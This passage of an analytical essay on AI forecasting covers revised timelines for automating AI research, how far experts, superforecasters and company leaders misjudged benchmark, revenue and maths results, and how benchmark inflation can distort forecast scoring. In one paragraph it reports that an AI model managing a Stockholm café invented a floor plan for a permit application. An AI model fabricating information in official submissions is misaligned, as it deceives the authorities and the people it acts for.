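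| Evidence | His reason for caution | Effect on his timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised 8,400% | The figure covers only 5.5 months | Shorter |
| Mythos made six months' progress in three | Its successor returned to the old pace | Shorter |
| Anthropic reported faster research | Coding is only part of research | Shorter |
| AI stayed at about 3% of the human cost on METR's tasks | One analysis of one benchmark | Shorter |
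| METR's time horizons doubled every four months | The tasks are well specified | None |
| AI disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry | OpenAI didn't say how much computing power it had used | Unclear |
| AI struggled to run businesses | Most new cafés fail too | Longer |

He also shortened his timeline because useful agents had arrived about a year earlier than he expected. METR's graph didn't change his estimate because the trend had continued as he predicted. Agents, revenue and Anthropic's research don't depend directly on benchmark scores, so much of his revision would still hold if the scores proved inflated. However, those three reasons overlap, since better coding agents caused much of the revenue growth.

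The cost figure reversed one of his arguments from January. He had thought more than half the gains in 2025 might have come from letting models compute for longer on each question, which would eventually make them more expensive than people. Redwood Research found that models were using more computing power mostly because they were doing longer tasks, which would also cost more if people did them.

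Wiblin was more cautious about Anthropic's claim that Mythos often had better research ideas than the company's staff. The model suggested a better direction 64% of the time when researchers had taken a wrong one, but only 20% of the time when they thought they had chosen well. AI models judged whether the suggestions were better.

He attributed the jump at Mythos to the model's unusual size, perhaps five times that of its predecessors, and expected similar jumps whenever a company trained a bigger model. But he warned that two data points were too few to settle the matter. METR's November estimate, which used later internal models, counts against his view that the faster pace had ended.

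The businesses belonged to Andon Labs, which put AI models in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, and the shop's from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three. The café's AI manager invented a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs although the café couldn't cook them. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulated vending machine business, models turned $500 into about $10,000, up from $1,000 a year earlier. Its designers think a good human player could make more than $60,000. Wiblin knew of no measure of whether AI was improving faster on messy work or on clean tasks, which he considered one of the most important open questions for forecasting.

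His milestone was the full automation of AI research and development. In January he would have been shocked to see it in 2027 and thought it plausible from 2029 or 2030. By July he could imagine it in 2027 and found 2028 plausible if trends continued. He still saw a real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s. Automated research might require a wider range of skills than coding, some of which current methods might not produce. Training on checkable tasks might not improve AI's performance on other tasks much, and a shortage of computing power might slow research even if AI replaced all the staff. Higher scores on existing benchmarks wouldn't settle any of these doubts.

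### How far off the forecasts were

Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, included the forecasts he had made as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

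| Benchmark | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hard maths problems | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, coding problems | 23% (Todd, well above each group's average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

The panel made its time-horizon forecasts in the spring of 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours. METR published the 3.1-hour figure for Mythos before the survey closed. The median expert expected a horizon of eight hours only by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2037. Eight hours was 2.4 doublings above the 1.5-hour record, so even METR's slower long-run trend would reach it in 2027. Optimistic forecasts could also be too high. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd had used Anthropic's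 capability index to guess a horizon of about six hours for Mythos, nearly twice what METR measured.

Todd gives two main reasons for his low forecasts. He had assumed that the pace of progress would be between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one since, but the faster trend continued. He had also underestimated how quickly low benchmark scores can rise. Early on, going from 10% to 20% is about as big a step as going from 2% to 4%.

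His verdict on company leaders is less precise. He says a forecaster would have done well to expect that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months, or up to three times as long. In January 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, company leaders expected AGI in two to five years. If those predictions also take up to three times as long, AGI would arrive between 2027 and 2040.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers an earlier period and scores forecasts on 38 questions from a tournament the institute held in 2022. For four of the AI questions, the table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

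| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition maths) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four, which agrees with Todd's ranking. But the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and both expected faster progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture than occurred. So the superforecasters don't seem to have underestimated AI because they generally expect technology to move slowly. They may also have learned from the mistake, because by spring 2026 their forecasts for METR's horizon and for AGI were slightly earlier than the experts'.

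Forecasters who expected fast progress predicted 2025 benchmark results well. Epoch AI analysed forecasts from 421 people, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They underestimated the result on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, predicting 62% when it was 82%, and overestimated the result on SWE-bench Verified.

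### Forecasts that didn't depend on benchmarks

When forecasts are scored against benchmark results, inflated results can make optimists look more accurate than they were. Suppose one forecaster predicts that the best model will score 60% on a test and another predicts 90%. The model scores 90%, but it would have scored 65% if no answers had leaked. The second forecaster predicted the score correctly, although the first had a better idea of what the model could do.

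This doesn't excuse every low forecast, because someone who expected companies to game the tests should have predicted high scores and less success outside the tests. The table lists outcomes that a developer couldn't have produced by training on test answers.

| Outcome | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion (Epoch AI's 421 forecasters) | $30.4 billion |
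| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | about $65 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most of the panel) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | about 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
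| Share of Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem, end of 2025 | 2% (Epoch AI's 421 forecasters) | about 0.6% |

Forecasters underestimated every outcome except public concern. Most correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Inflated benchmarks can't explain why the forecasts for revenue and maths were too low, so the optimists' better record is at least partly real.

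The errors in older forecasts fit the circularity worry better. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power, publication counts and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Inflated benchmark scores are one possible explanation for this pattern. In 2025 and 2026, however, revenue also beat the forecasts.

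Todd calls revenue his favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game. Companies could still inflate their sales by charging less than their models cost to run, but Wiblin reports that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models had risen above 70%. Annualised revenue also multiplies a single month's sales by twelve, so it can exaggerate a brief surge. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

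*AI 2027* underestimated revenue, though overall it predicted faster progress than has occurred. The AI Futures Project estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised this to about 75% in July. Commercial success can therefore exceed a forecast even when technical progress is slower than predicted.

The maths results are the clearest case in which discounting a benchmark made a forecast worse. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by December 2027, partly because he thought solving FrontierMath problems, which have known answers, might be much easier than producing new insights. In maths, that gap turned out to be small. Wiblin wrote in July that the renaissance he had once expected in AI mathematics hadn't arrived, but by October AI had solved hundreds more open problems. At running a business, however,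 models remained far worse than their scores on tidy professional tasks would suggest. How much to discount a benchmark therefore depends on what the forecaster wants to predict.

### Accuracy over 18 months and dates for AGI

These forecasts are much weaker evidence about who to trust than the same number of independent forecasts would be, because they tended to succeed or fail together. If the four AI outcomes listed above from the 2022 tournament were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' probabilities as on the superforecasters'. But all four depended largely on how quickly language models improved. If they were a single event, the ratio would be only 2 to 4, the range for the individual questions. Todd's comparisons have the same weakness, since most depended on whether the faster trend after 2024 would continue. A forecaster who guessed right about that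 trend could have looked accurate on maths, coding, time horizons and revenue.

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly. But extending a trend doesn't show how high a score AGI would require.

People can also agree about benchmarks and disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI cites Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades. A crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmark progress means. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well on the 2025 questions as people who expected them later. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly found almost no correlation between accuracy on its short-term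 questions and beliefs about long-term risks to humanity.

The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.
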